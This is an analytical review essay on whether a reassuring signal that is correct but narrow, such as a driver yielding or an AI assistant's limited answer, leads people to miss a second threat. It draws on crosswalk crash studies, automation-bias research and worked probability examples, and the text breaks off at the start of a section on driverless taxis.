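# Do Reassuring Machine Signals Divert Attention from Other Threats? Evidence from Pedestrian Crossings and AI Assistants

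## Multiple-threat collisions and the question they raise about AI assistants

In a multiple-threat collision, a vehicle stops for a pedestrian and blocks the view between the pedestrian and a second vehicle travelling in the same direction in the next lane. The pedestrian walks out in front of the stopped vehicle and is hit by the second one. Van Houten's *Advance Yield Markings* cites research on these collisions going back to 1972. They account for a small share of recorded pedestrian crashes, though police reports may well miss some.

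The first driver in such a crash has usually seen the pedestrian, stopped, and perhaps waved. The pedestrian was right to conclude that this driver would wait, but that conclusion applied only to the driver's own lane. AI assistants (programs such as chatbots that answer questions in ordinary language) often give answers that are similarly correct but limited to one thing. The question is whether such an answer makes users more likely to overlook a risk it didn't address.

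### Anatomy of the collision

In this example, a road has two lanes in the same direction and a marked crosswalk with no traffic light. A pedestrian waits at the right-hand curb. A minivan in the right lane stops just short of the crosswalk, and another car pulls up behind it. In the left lane, a car approaches at 30 miles per hour (44 feet per second). Each lane is 12 feet wide, and the minivan and the approaching car are each 6 feet wide and centered in their lanes. The pedestrian walks at 3.5 feet per second, the speed that Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026), part of California's manual on traffic signs and signals, recommends for calculating crossing times. The calculation assumes that the car arrives just as the pedestrian steps into its path.

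| Seconds after leaving the curb | Where the pedestrian is | How far away the second car is | Can they see each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At the curb | 189 feet | No |
| 1 | In front of the van | 145 feet | No |
| 2 | Still in front of the van | 101 feet | No |
| 2.6 | Level with the van's left side | 75 feet | Yes, for the first time |
| 3.4 | On the line between the lanes | 38 feet | Yes |
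| 4.3 | In the second car's path | 0 feet | Collision |

So the pedestrian and the second driver have 1.7 seconds and 75 feet in which to notice each other and respond. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), a US handbook for road designers, gives 75 feet as the stopping distance at 30 to 35 miles per hour, including the driver's reaction time. By that figure, an alert driver would stop just short of the pedestrian. The figure looks optimistic, because a driver who takes one second to react has already traveled 44 feet, and stopping in the remaining 31 would mean braking about as hard as tires can grip a dry road. A child who runs at twice the walking speed halves the distance. Children are also easier to hide. Van Houten points out that a small car can hide a child, while it takes a van, a truck or a large sport utility vehicle to hide an adult completely.

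The van's stop is a reassuring signal, meaning any output that states or implies that it is safe to go on. A wave, a light, an "all clear" and a confident answer all count, as does the silence of an alarm that would sound if there were danger. A signal's scope is the set of risks it gives information about, which here are those in the right lane. The pedestrian can't tell from the van's stop whether a car is coming in the left lane, how fast it is going, or whether its driver knows that someone is crossing.

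A careful pedestrian would respond to the van's stop by checking for other vehicles. In the National Academies' task analysis, the pedestrian expects that another vehicle may be coming, looks and listens for it, judges whether it is slowing, and enters the crosswalk only once it too has stopped or yielded. The handbook presents this as a best case, not as typical behavior.

The van also hides the pedestrian from the second driver, but that driver can see the van, and a van standing at a crosswalk is a strong sign that somebody is in front of it. Thomas, Cynecki and colleagues (2018) explain to road-safety practitioners in *Multiple Threat Crash* that the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model traffic law for US states, forbids a driver coming from behind to pass a vehicle that has stopped at a crosswalk to let a pedestrian cross. The Arizona Legislature's *Right-of-way at crosswalk* has almost the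 same wording. The van's stop should therefore warn the second driver as well as reassure the pedestrian about the van's lane, but in the collision the pedestrian is reassured and the driver misses the warning.

Fisher, Collura and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Effect of Advance Yield Markings and Symbolic Signs*, describe the yielding motorist as creating the potential threat from the next lane, so the danger depends on a courtesy. It also depends largely on where that motorist stops. Van Houten points to vehicles that stop too close to the crosswalk, as do Fisher and Garay-Vega (2010) in *Advanced Yield Markings and Drivers' Performance in Response to Multiple-Threat Scenarios*. Road authorities can paint an advance yield line 20 to 50 feet back from the crosswalk. A driver who stops there makes the same offer to the pedestrian, but the empty road in front of the vehicle lets the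 pedestrian and the second driver see each other.

### The same question about an AI assistant

Suppose a café owner receives a twelve-page supply contract and asks an AI assistant whether it allows her thirty days to pay each invoice. The assistant correctly answers that it does, citing clause 6. But clause 11 requires the café to indemnify the supplier, which means covering the supplier's losses and legal costs if a customer sues over the goods, whoever was at fault. The owner signs the contract without asking about indemnities, which the assistant has not mentioned.

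Clause 11 is an unflagged risk, meaning one that the system does not point out. Here the risk lies outside the scope of the answer. If she had asked for every clause that could cost her money and the assistant had left out clause 11, the risk would have been within scope and the assistant would have missed it.

Checking an assistant's answer can expose a wrong signal, but it does not reveal what a narrow one leaves out. Suppose the assistant had told her thirty days when the contract allowed ten. She could have caught the mistake by reading clause 6, so the usual advice to verify what an AI system tells you would have protected her. The assistant's actual answer was correct, so rereading clause 6 would only confirm it and would not lead her to the indemnity in clause 11. Real answers do not always fit one category. If the assistant had added "you're good to sign" after its correct statement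 about payment, the signal would have become broad and wrong.

Most research on how people rely on machines deals with wrong signals, and its vocabulary reflects this. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, takes its definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues: the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated recommendation, as when a recruiter accepts a score that plainly doesn't fit the applicant. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated system did not report it.

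The café owner's mistake is an omission error in that broad sense, but it doesn't fit the original wording well. Mosier and colleagues wrote of a system that *fails* to detect a problem, which suggests an alarm that should have sounded, but nobody had set the assistant to look for indemnities. An experiment that reports omission errors may therefore involve either a faulty detector or a working one with a narrower job than people supposed, and readers can tell which only from the details of the set-up.

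Road research also has an example of a narrow signal. Some automated vehicles have external displays, which use lights, text or projections to show information to people outside. In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) observe that these displays mainly show the vehicle's state and intentions, while the critical hazard at a multi-lane crossing may be another vehicle that it hides from view.

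The crossing and the contract differ in a few ways, and the most important is that the crossing has a second driver. A multiple-threat collision normally takes two failures, and the second driver could have prevented it by slowing down even if the pedestrian never looked. The contract has no equivalent of that driver. Crash records count the two failures together, so they cannot establish on their own that the first driver's stop diverted the pedestrian's attention. The owner also has all evening to read the contract and can scroll to clause 11 whenever she wants, while the pedestrian has a blocked view and about four seconds. These last two differences ought to make the owner's mistake easier to avoid. If she makes it anyway, something other than a blocked view or a lack of time must explain it.

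### Four ways to miss the second threat

A reassuring signal could lead someone to miss a threat in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

The simplest explanation is that the signal blocks the view. The van's body hides the left lane, and an empty van parked in the same place would hide it equally well. Something similar happens in the crash type that the Pedestrian Safety Guide and Countermeasure Selection System's *Crash Type Definitions* call "Dart/Dash", in which a pedestrian walks or runs into the road and the motorist may not see them until an instant before the impact. Such a crash can happen without anyone reassuring the pedestrian. The way to test for a blocked view is to keep the signal and restore the view, for instance by having the van stop thirty feet back. If pedestrians then notice the oncoming car, the van's body was the problem. A fall in crashes alone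 wouldn't prove this, because the second driver can now see better too, so someone has to watch the pedestrians. An AI assistant seldom blocks the view in this sense, though it comes close when a user reads its summary and never opens the document.

The space behind an object can also look empty when it is only hidden. Ekroll, Svalebjørg and colleagues (2021) describe this illusion, familiar from magic tricks, in *The illusion of absence*. They suggest that it contributes to some road accidents, but say that the idea needs testing. They expect it mainly with narrow obstructions, such as the roof pillar beside a windshield, because people tend to know that they can't see past a large one. The illusion is therefore a doubtful explanation for why a pedestrian steps out from in front of a van.

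Another possibility is that the signal captures attention. The person is busy with the driver's wave or the assistant's answer and does not notice a threat in plain sight, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. This can happen even when someone is looking straight at the threat. Ekroll and colleagues stress that people have no sense of it happening to them, which is why a car can seem to have come from nowhere. Eye tracking would reveal it if the person's gaze landed on the car or the clause but they could not report it afterwards. The content of the signal should also make little difference. A driver who waved at a friend on the far sidewalk would do as much harm as one who waved the pedestrian across, provided that both were equally distracting. The effect should also be brief. If distraction was the only problem, the café owner who returns to the contract the next morning has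 a fair chance of spotting clause 11.

People may also read the signal as covering more than it does. The pedestrian takes the wave to mean that the road is clear, and the owner thinks the assistant has "checked the contract". More time or calm won't correct this, because it is a false belief about what someone else has done. The direct test is to ask people what they took the driver's wave to mean about the left lane. They should be asked after they have decided, since asking earlier would remind them to look. A second test is to state the scope in the answer, for example "I looked only at the payment terms". If people then find the indemnity clause, they had been reading too much into the answer.

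Finally, the signal may end the search early, even when the person fully understands its scope. The owner opened the contract because she was worried about cash flow, and she closed it once the answer settled that worry. If asked afterwards, she would correctly say that the assistant had looked only at payment, so a statement of scope should change little. The evidence would be that she never opened the pages after clause 6, though she would have passed through them if she had been hunting for the payment terms herself. At the crossing, it would be a pedestrian who kept glancing to the left until the van stopped and then did not glance again, even with a clear view of the far lane. Making people read to the end, or look once more before the lane line, ought to help.

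Overreading and early stopping are easy to confuse, because someone who believes that the assistant has checked everything will also stop reading. Experimenters cannot distinguish the two from reading time or missed clauses alone. They also need to know what the person believed the assistant had checked.

All of these tests also need a comparison group that received no signal, because plenty of people sign contracts without reading the indemnity clause, and some pedestrians step out without looking regardless of what the nearest driver does. The claim that the answer diverted the café owner implies that owners like her, with the same contract but no assistant, would have found clause 11 more often than owners who used one. The assistant could also have the opposite effect, since an owner who no longer has to hunt for the payment terms saves ten minutes and may use them to read the rest of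 the contract.

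## What theory predicts about search after a reassuring signal

A correct all-clear about one risk should lower a person's estimate of that risk and leave their estimates of other risks unchanged, unless the risks are connected. Probability theory gives the size of each change, which provides a standard for judging how people respond. The numbers in the café example below are invented.

### One check, two risks

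Suppose that 10 percent of supply contracts have payment terms that would hurt the café owner and that, independently, 5 percent have a dangerous indemnity clause. Her assistant checks only the payment terms. It flags 90 percent of the contracts with harmful payment terms and clears 95 percent of the rest.

Out of 1,000 contracts, 100 have bad payment terms, and the assistant wrongly clears 10 of them. It also clears 855 of the other 900. Of the 865 cleared contracts, 10 have bad payment terms, so an all-clear lowers the payment risk from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent. If bad payment terms and the indemnity clause are independent, about 43 of the 865 contain the clause, the same 5 percent as before the all-clear.

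The owner is right to feel better about the contract as a whole, since the chance that it has at least one of these problems has dropped from 14.5 to 6.1 percent. Most of the remaining risk is in the indemnity. Before she asked the assistant, bad payment terms were twice as likely as a bad indemnity, but after its answer a bad indemnity is more than four times as likely as bad payment terms. If she has time to read only one clause closely, she should now read the indemnity.

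Suppose instead that she takes the answer to cover the whole contract. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds of a problem by the probability of the evidence if the problem exists, divided by its probability if the problem doesn't. For payment terms, that ratio is 0.10 to 0.95, or about 0.105. If she applies it to the indemnity as well, the odds fall from 0.053 to 0.0055, and her estimate of the probability falls to about 0.0055. The true probability is still 0.05, so her estimate is about nine times too low.

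Whether that matters depends on the stakes. Suppose looking for the clause takes 1 unit of effort and always finds it, and missing it means a loss of 100 units. If she doesn't look, her expected loss is 5, so she should look. But she estimates that loss at only 0.55, so she signs without looking. With a loss below 20, looking wouldn't be worth the effort anyway, and with a loss above roughly 180, she would look despite her mistaken estimate.

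This makes pedestrians' failure to look harder to explain. A glance to the left takes a second and a collision may be fatal, so the harm from a collision is far more than 180 times the burden of looking. A pedestrian who made only this ninefold mistake would still look. People who step out without looking either take the first driver's stop as a near-guarantee that the next lane is safe, or they don't weigh probabilities at all and another mechanism, such as ending the search early, explains their behavior.

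A little doubt about scope should also be enough to make looking worthwhile. Suppose the owner is 90 percent sure that the assistant checked indemnities, and assumes that it checks them as well as payment terms. Her estimate is then 0.0104, and looking is still just worth the effort. She has to be about 91 percent sure before skipping her own check seems sensible.

### When the risks are connected

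Independence is often a poor assumption, because a supplier who writes harsh payment terms may well write harsh indemnities too. Suppose bad payment terms turn up in 53 percent of the contracts with the indemnity clause and 8 percent of those without it. The assistant then clears half of the contracts with the clause and about 88 percent of the rest, so its all-clear lowers the indemnity risk from 0.05 to about 0.029.

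| What the owner assumes | Payment risk | Indemnity risk | Expected loss if she doesn't look for the indemnity | Is looking worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer yet | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5 | Yes |
| All-clear, risks independent | 0.012 | 0.05 | 5 | Yes |
| All-clear, wrongly applied to both risks | 0.012 | 0.0055 | 0.55 | No |
| All-clear, risks connected | 0.012 | 0.029 | 2.9 | Yes |

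When problems tend to occur together, it is therefore reasonable to relax somewhat about the second risk, although in this example she should still look. Participants in an experiment who search less for a second problem after an all-clear about the first may be relying on their experience that problems occur together. Experimenters can call that a mistake only if they know how the two risks are related and have given participants a fair chance to learn this.

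At the crossing, the connection is reversed, because the stopped van makes the left lane more dangerous by preventing the pedestrian and drivers in that lane from seeing each other. It also makes the lane harder to check, since the pedestrian has to stop and lean out past the van. Even someone who interprets the signal perfectly faces a greater risk and a harder check than on an empty road.

An AI assistant that answers a question about a contract doesn't usually make other risks greater or harder to see. Clause 11 is just as dangerous, and just as easy to find, whether or not the owner asks about clause 6. The case is more like the van's if she works from a summary that omits clause 11, and most like it when a system changes the thing it reports on. For example, a coding assistant might repair a fault in a program and correctly report that the fault is gone, but open a security hole in the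 process. The repair would then have produced both the reassurance and the new danger, as the van did by stopping. A way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the second risk would have been smaller, or easier to see, if the system had done nothing.

### Compliance and reliance

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has long used the term "reliance" for holding off on precautions as long as an alarm stays silent. Meyer distinguished reliance from compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and again in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

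*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains that compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are genuine, while reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are safe. In the café example, the assistant flags 135 of 1,000 contracts and is right about 90, so its positive predictive value is 67 percent. Of the 865 contracts it doesn't flag, 855 are safe, so its negative predictive value is 98.8 percent.

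That 98.8 percent applies only to payment terms. If the risks are independent, the same all-clear has a negative predictive value of 95 percent for the indemnity. This equals the share of contracts that lack the clause, so the owner could assume its absence just as safely without the assistant. A single accuracy figure for an all-clear is therefore easy to misread.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether people keep the two responses separate. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and judged whether each grid contained a 3. Half of the grids did. In some blocks of trials, a red cue meaning "threat" or a green cue meaning "no threat" appeared before the grid. The researchers measured how willing participants were to report a threat after each type of cue and compared that with blocks without cues. Reliance was the extra reluctance to report a threat after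 a green cue.

Two of the groups differed only in how often a red cue was right, 75 percent of the time in one and 95 percent in the other. A green cue was right 90 percent of the time in both. The group with the less accurate red cue showed no reliance on green, while the other group did rely on it, although the accuracy of red should not have affected how people treated green. By contrast, changing the accuracy of the green cue had no significant effect on compliance with the red cue. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports the same asymmetry in response times, but not in people's stated confidence.

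Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found something similar in a busier task. They had 32 students keep a drifting target centered with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Some also had an aid that alerted them when it detected a fault in the gauge reading. One version of the aid gave frequent false alarms but never missed a fault, so silence meant there was no fault. Students with that version should have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent, but they steered clearly worse in those periods than students with a perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues take this as a sign that those students were still watching the gauge.

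Another version of the aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. Dixon and colleagues had told the students in advance which kind of error to expect, and the students kept checking when the aid was silent. They went along with its silence on only 5 percent of the faults it missed. They also responded to its alarms about as fast as students with the perfect aid did, in roughly 0.4 seconds.

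These results don't support the idea that people accept any all-clear. If anything, the participants trusted too little. Wiczorek and colleagues calculate that their students would have done better by obeying the cues. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* also found excessive caution, among non-professionals interpreting computer-aided detection, software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. They called patients back for more tests at high rates even when the probability of cancer was at or near zero. Their decisions closely followed their own estimates of that probability, which suggests that the estimates were the problem.

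But unlike the café owner, participants in both alarm experiments learned after every trial whether they had been right, and they used an aid that often made errors. The owner may not discover the indemnity for years. The participants also had only one kind of fault to find with the aid's help, so neither experiment could show reassurance about one risk spreading to another. Both do show that people apply evidence about one signal to another when they shouldn't, because false alarms made participants trust the aid's silence less.

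### Where the attention goes

The term "reliance" describes what people do but doesn't explain why. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and complacency (monitoring an automated system too little) and explained both through attention. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, a complacent operator may be working hard while focusing on the tasks that aren't automated.

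Eye tracking allows a more direct test. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded where people looked while they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground and checked the drone's systems with help from an automated monitor. According to Dixon and colleagues' later summary, frequent false alarms drew participants' gaze toward the system gauges and away from the other tasks.

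When there are two risks, the attention account can predict that a reassuring signal will help or harm. If the café owner thinks of checking payment terms and checking indemnities as separate jobs, a reassuring answer about payment gives her more time for the indemnities, and the assistant makes her safer. If she sees both as one job, "checking the contract", and thinks that job is done, she stops checking both and turns to the lunch service. The prediction therefore depends on how she divides up her work, which experimenters seldom ask about.

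The alarm experiments can't show which outcome is more likely. The perfect aid in Dixon and colleagues' study should have freed attention for steering. They report a possible improvement in steering over having no aid, just short of statistical significance, but the average errors they print are higher with the aid (131) than without it (98). The students also knew they had to steer, whereas someone who hasn't thought of an indemnity clause doesn't know to check for one, so freeing their attention gives them no particular reason to look for it.

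The account also predicts that workload matters. The owner should be more likely to neglect clause 11 during a busy lunch than on a free evening. If people with nothing else to do missed the second risk as often as busy people did, competition for attention would be a poor explanation. A better one would be that they misunderstood what the signal covered or stopped searching early.

### "AI omission trust"

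The most recent proposal comes from medicine. In *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI systems that advise clinicians, Karraz and Shahin (2026) coin the term "AI omission trust" for treating a missing alert or a low-risk score as evidence that the patient is safe, regardless of how often the system misses things. They suggest that clinicians do this because they trust the system, and that time pressure makes them welcome a reason to stop looking. They expect the problem to grow as trust in these systems increases.

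The main illustration is a thought experiment in which a radiology department uses software that detects 95 percent of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When the software flags something, the radiologist must record an independent assessment before seeing what it found. No such rule applies when the software reports "no findings". When the software misses a nodule, as it does 5 percent of the time, the radiologist looks less carefully and misses it too, and the record shows a human oversight.

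Whether the radiologist was wrong to relax depends on the 95 percent figure, how common nodules are, and how often the software clears healthy patients. If 5 percent of patients have a nodule and the software correctly clears 90 percent of the others, "no findings" lowers the chance of a nodule from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent. Some relaxation about nodules is then reasonable, but it would be a mistake to relax too much. If the software looks only for nodules, "no findings" gives no information about a broken rib on the same film, so it doesn't justify giving the whole film a quicker look.

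Karraz and Shahin don't separate these two situations. Their radiology case is a miss within the system's scope, but another of their examples fits a narrow signal better. They suggest that staff may recheck vital signs less often after a low score from a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Those checks can also reveal internal bleeding, which a sepsis score may do little to detect.

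They present AI omission trust as distinct from automation bias, which in their account requires an active recommendation. But Mosier and colleagues' older, wider definition, which Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach quote, includes omission errors such as the radiologist's mistake. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) used the term this way in the same branch of medicine. In *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, they studied how clinicians read mammograms when the software had failed to detect the cancer.

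Meyer's "reliance" is even closer, since it means relaxing precautions when there is no alert. Karraz and Shahin propose comparing how often clinicians make their own checks after a negative AI result with how often they do so when no AI is present, which resembles the measure that Wiczorek and colleagues used. The phenomenon they describe is mostly one that earlier research had already described under other names. Their reference list includes a 2012 review of automation bias but none of the work by Meyer, Dixon and Wickens, Mosier or Alberdi.

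Two of Karraz and Shahin's claims go further, and neither holds up well as stated. One is that this kind of harm is "constitutively invisible" in incident records because the system produced no output to log. But a "no findings" report and a low-risk score are both outputs that a hospital can store, and Karraz and Shahin recommend that incident reports record what the AI system produced. Their point that investigators may not think to ask about a system that raised no alarm is more plausible.

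Cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's, could work even when the machine stays silent. The other claim is that it can't, because silence offers no moment at which to intervene. But the gap in the radiology example comes from the department's rule, which applies only to flagged films. The department could require an independent assessment of every film before showing any result. Karraz and Shahin make a similar recommendation, that systems prompt clinicians to check for themselves after a negative result in high-risk settings. For a narrow signal, the assessment would have to cover the whole film, because a radiologist who commits to an opinion about nodules alone could still miss the rib.

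Karraz and Shahin offer no data and describe AI omission trust as a proposition to test. They suggest simulations in which researchers plant abnormalities that the software misses and compare clinicians who have the software with clinicians who don't. That would measure excessive reliance on the software for findings it was built to detect. To test whether a correct all-clear diverts people from other threats, researchers would also have to plant something the software was never built to find, such as the broken rib, on films where its report about nodules is right.

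## Crash records and roadside observation

Researchers can't safely put a hidden second car on a real road, so evidence from real crossings comes from police reports and curbside observers. These sources give a fair idea of where and how often multiple-threat collisions happen, but they are much weaker evidence of why the pedestrian kept walking.

### Marked and unmarked crosswalks

The crash figures come mainly from the Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* (2005), by Zegeer and colleagues. They chose 1,000 marked crosswalks in 30 US cities and matched each with an unmarked crossing nearby, typically on the opposite side of the same intersection. None of the sites had a traffic signal or a stop sign facing the main road. The researchers collected about five years of crash reports for each site, mostly from 1994 to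 1998.

More people use marked crossings than unmarked ones, so a raw count of crashes would make marked crossings look more dangerous than they are. Observers therefore counted pedestrians at both crossings in a pair during the same hour, and Zegeer and colleagues scaled those counts up to a full day. Marked crossings averaged 312 pedestrians a day and unmarked ones 155. The researchers used these volumes to calculate how many crashes the marked crossings would have had if both kinds were equally safe for each person crossing.

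| Lanes on the road | Crashes expected at marked crossings | Crashes that happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 37.6 | 37 |
| Three or four | 77.6 | 94 |
| Five or more | 45.7 | 57 |

Markings made no difference to pedestrian crash rates on two-lane roads. On wider roads, marked crossings had higher crash rates than unmarked ones, but after the researchers allowed for traffic, the difference appeared only above about 12,000 vehicles a day on roads without a raised median and 15,000 on roads with one.

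There were only 229 crashes, or one per site every 44 years, so any comparison of crash types depends on small numbers. Multiple-threat collisions accounted for 33 of the 188 crashes at marked crossings (17.6 percent) and none of the 41 at unmarked crossings. Zegeer and colleagues found no other crash type that differed more between marked and unmarked crossings.

The absence of multiple-threat collisions at unmarked crossings is slightly less striking given that 23 of the 41 crashes there happened on two-lane roads. These roads usually have one lane in each direction, so there is no second lane in which a car could be hidden. The other 18 crashes happened on wider roads. If multiple-threat collisions made up the same share of crashes at marked and unmarked crossings on those wider roads, the chance of finding none among 18 would be about 2 percent, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation.

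Multiple-threat collisions explain only part of why marked crossings did worse. Across all the wider roads, marked crossings had 151 crashes and unmarked ones had 18, while the marked crossings had about 2.7 times as many pedestrians. Marked crossings therefore had roughly three times as many crashes per pedestrian. Without the 33 multiple-threat collisions, they would still have had about 2.4 times as many. Either something else made the marked crossings more dangerous, or the one-hour counts gave a poor estimate of how many people used them.

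In the federal study, drivers going straight ahead who failed to yield accounted for 41.5 percent of the crashes at marked crossings, a larger share than multiple-threat collisions did. *The Marked Crosswalk Dilemma* (Mitman, Ragland and Zegeer, 2008), however, describes multiple-threat collisions as the most common kind at these crossings.

### The "false sense of security"

Traffic engineers have argued about marked crosswalks since 1972, when Bruce Herms published a study of intersections in San Diego. *When is a crosswalk unsafe*, a guide for residents of Jordan, Minnesota, still gives his figures. Marked crosswalks had about two and a half times as many pedestrians as unmarked ones, but about six times as many accidents. Herms suggested that pedestrians were less cautious in marked crosswalks.

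The phrase "false sense of security" then spread through official guidance. Streetsblog Chicago's *Traffic engineers still rely on a flawed 1970s study to reject crosswalks* (2016) found it in Washington State's crosswalk guidelines and in a 2011 federal memo about colorful crosswalk designs. As the title suggests, Streetsblog thinks the San Diego study was too weak to justify the phrase.

The dispute is about reassurance from painted markings, which are there before any driver acts. So even if markings make people careless, a driver's stop may not have the same effect.

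A second explanation is that more drivers may stop at marked crossings, so more stopped cars can hide other cars from pedestrians. Zegeer and colleagues mention this possibility, which doesn't require pedestrians to be careless. It explains why all 33 multiple-threat collisions happened at marked crossings, because such a collision can't happen unless a driver has stopped.

The people who use marked crossings may also differ from those who use unmarked ones. On multilane roads, 81 percent of the older adults and 76 percent of the young children observed used the marked crossing, compared with 66 percent of pedestrians of all ages across the whole study. People aged 65 and over had more crashes than expected from their numbers. Zegeer and colleagues also suspect that a new crosswalk draws some vulnerable people away from the nearest traffic signal. This could help explain the general excess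 of crashes at marked crossings, but it is a less obvious reason for the excess of multiple-threat collisions.

### Where pedestrians look

If markings make pedestrians careless, people should look for traffic less often after a city paints a crosswalk. Knoblauch and colleagues tested this in *Pedestrian Crosswalk Case Studies*, a report for the Federal Highway Administration. They watched 11 intersections in four cities before and after the city painted a crosswalk or, in one case, made an existing one more visible. Observers noted whether each lone pedestrian looked for traffic at the curb and in each lane.

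Among people who used the crosswalk when no vehicle was approaching, the share who looked while at the curb fell from 66.7 to 54.5 percent, but the share who looked while crossing rose from 74.5 to 85.2 percent. No other change was statistically significant. At least 95 percent of pedestrians looked at some point, with or without markings. Knoblauch and colleagues concluded that there was "absolutely no evidence" that markings make people less vigilant as they cross.

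That is a little strong, given that people looked less often before leaving the curb. Zegeer and colleagues describe this research as finding a small *increase* in scanning before people stepped into the street, but the curb figures show the opposite. Looks during the crossing did become more common, and they matter more for a multiple-threat collision because the second car is hidden from the curb. The streets were fairly narrow and had low speed limits, so the result may not apply to the busy, wide roads where marked crossings had more crashes.

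*Driver/Pedestrian Behavior at Marked and Unmarked Crosswalks in the Tahoe Basin* (Mitman, Cooper and colleagues, 2010) reported a bigger difference in looking. In June 2008, observers watched nine crossings near Lake Tahoe in California, three of them on the same four-lane road.

| | Fox Street (marked) | Bear Street (marked) | Deer Street (unmarked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 276 | 278 | 286 |
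| Looked more than twice | 5% | 2% | 26% |
| Looked only one way | 7% | 18% | 1% |
| Ran at some point | 5% | 6% | 44% |
| Found all four lanes clear | 28% | 13% | 76% |
| No driver yielded immediately | 30% | 14% | 80% |
| Multiple-threat situations | 8 | 8 | 4 |

People at the marked crossings looked less, which could reflect a false sense of security, but they also faced different drivers. At Deer Street hardly any drivers stopped, so most pedestrians waited for a gap in all four lanes, and many ran. Finding a gap like that takes more looking than crossing in front of a driver who has already slowed down. The observers also recorded only how people looked before they entered the first lane, so the figures can't show whether anyone looked past a stopped car before entering the next one.

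The bottom row counts crossings in which a driver in the first lane yielded and a driver in the next lane, going the same way, did not. The differences in that row aren't statistically significant, and they disappear if the comparison includes only crossings in which at least one driver yielded immediately. Among those crossings, this happened in about 4 percent at Fox Street, 3 percent at Bear Street and 7 percent at Deer Street. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that marked crossings produce more multiple-threat situations simply because more drivers stop.

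An earlier study in the San Francisco Bay Area had similar results. According to Mitman and colleagues, drivers there yielded less at the unmarked crossing in all six pairs of sites, while pedestrians looked significantly more in only two. Multiple-threat situations were significantly less common at the unmarked crossing in three of the five multilane pairs. At Tahoe, they report more looking at the unmarked crossing in four of five pairs. One of those four results is doubtful because they print identical counts for looking and for how assertively people crossed. Across both studies, the difference in yielding is more consistent than the difference in looking.

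### A slow shuttle in Rochester

An automated vehicle that always stopped for pedestrians would give them a very reliable signal about its own lane. Morris, Craig and colleagues (2024) studied what happened in the next lane in *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle*. They studied the Med City Mover, a small automated shuttle that carried passengers and a human operator around downtown Rochester, Minnesota, at up to about 11 miles per hour. Stories of drivers aggressively overtaking the shuttle at crosswalks prompted the research.

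The researchers worked in pairs on 27 days. At crosswalks without signals, one put a foot in the road while an approaching vehicle still had room to stop. If the driver yielded, the researcher waved, made sure traffic in every other lane was yielding too, and crossed. The second researcher recorded what the drivers did. When members of the public wanted to cross, the researchers stood back and recorded those crossings instead.

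Crossings that involved the shuttle had fewer failures to yield (0.16 per crossing) than those with only ordinary vehicles (0.74). The danger came from drivers who went around the shuttle. Morris and colleagues counted multiple-threat passes, in which a driver overtakes a vehicle that has stopped for a pedestrian. There were 10 in 55 crossings with the shuttle and 5 in 924 crossings at the same sites without it. The rate with the shuttle, 18 per 100 crossings, was roughly 34 times the rate without it, about 0.5 per 100.

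The shuttle's tendency to stop must account for some of this difference, but probably not all of it. Even if ordinary drivers had stopped in only one crossing out of five, the 5 passes would amount to 2.7 per 100 stops, about a seventh of the shuttle's rate. Location also matters, since drivers at a busier site away from the shuttle's route made 20 such passes in 556 crossings, or 3.6 per 100.

Morris and colleagues looked for the cause in three follow-up experiments. At the Minnesota State Fair, 85 visitors watched videos in which they followed either the shuttle or a white van until it stopped at a crosswalk. When the vehicle had been traveling at 10 miles per hour, 62 percent chose to pass the shuttle and 56 percent the van. At 25 miles per hour, 49 percent chose to pass the shuttle and 44 percent the van. Speed had a statistically significant effect but vehicle type did not, so the shuttle's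 slowness seems to have mattered more than its unusual appearance.

The hazard lights that the shuttle flashed when it yielded were probably a problem as well. In an online survey, 56 percent of the people who saw an image of those lights thought the shuttle was loading or unloading passengers, and a driver who believes that may see no reason to wait. In a driving simulator study with 46 participants, people who saw a text-and-icon message on the back of the shuttle were almost 40 percent less likely to make a multiple-threat pass than people who saw the flashing lights.

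The Rochester study is about the second driver, who should have taken the shuttle's stop as a warning and often didn't. It provides no evidence that pedestrians trusted the shuttle too much, because many of them were researchers told to check every lane, and the study did not measure where members of the public looked. It does show that a vehicle can be better than human drivers at yielding and still make the next lane more dangerous.

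### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis travel faster than the shuttle, so drivers may be less tempted to overtake them. Several 2026 incidents involving a pedestrian and a Waymo taxi resemble a multiple-threat collision in some respects, but none is a clear example.

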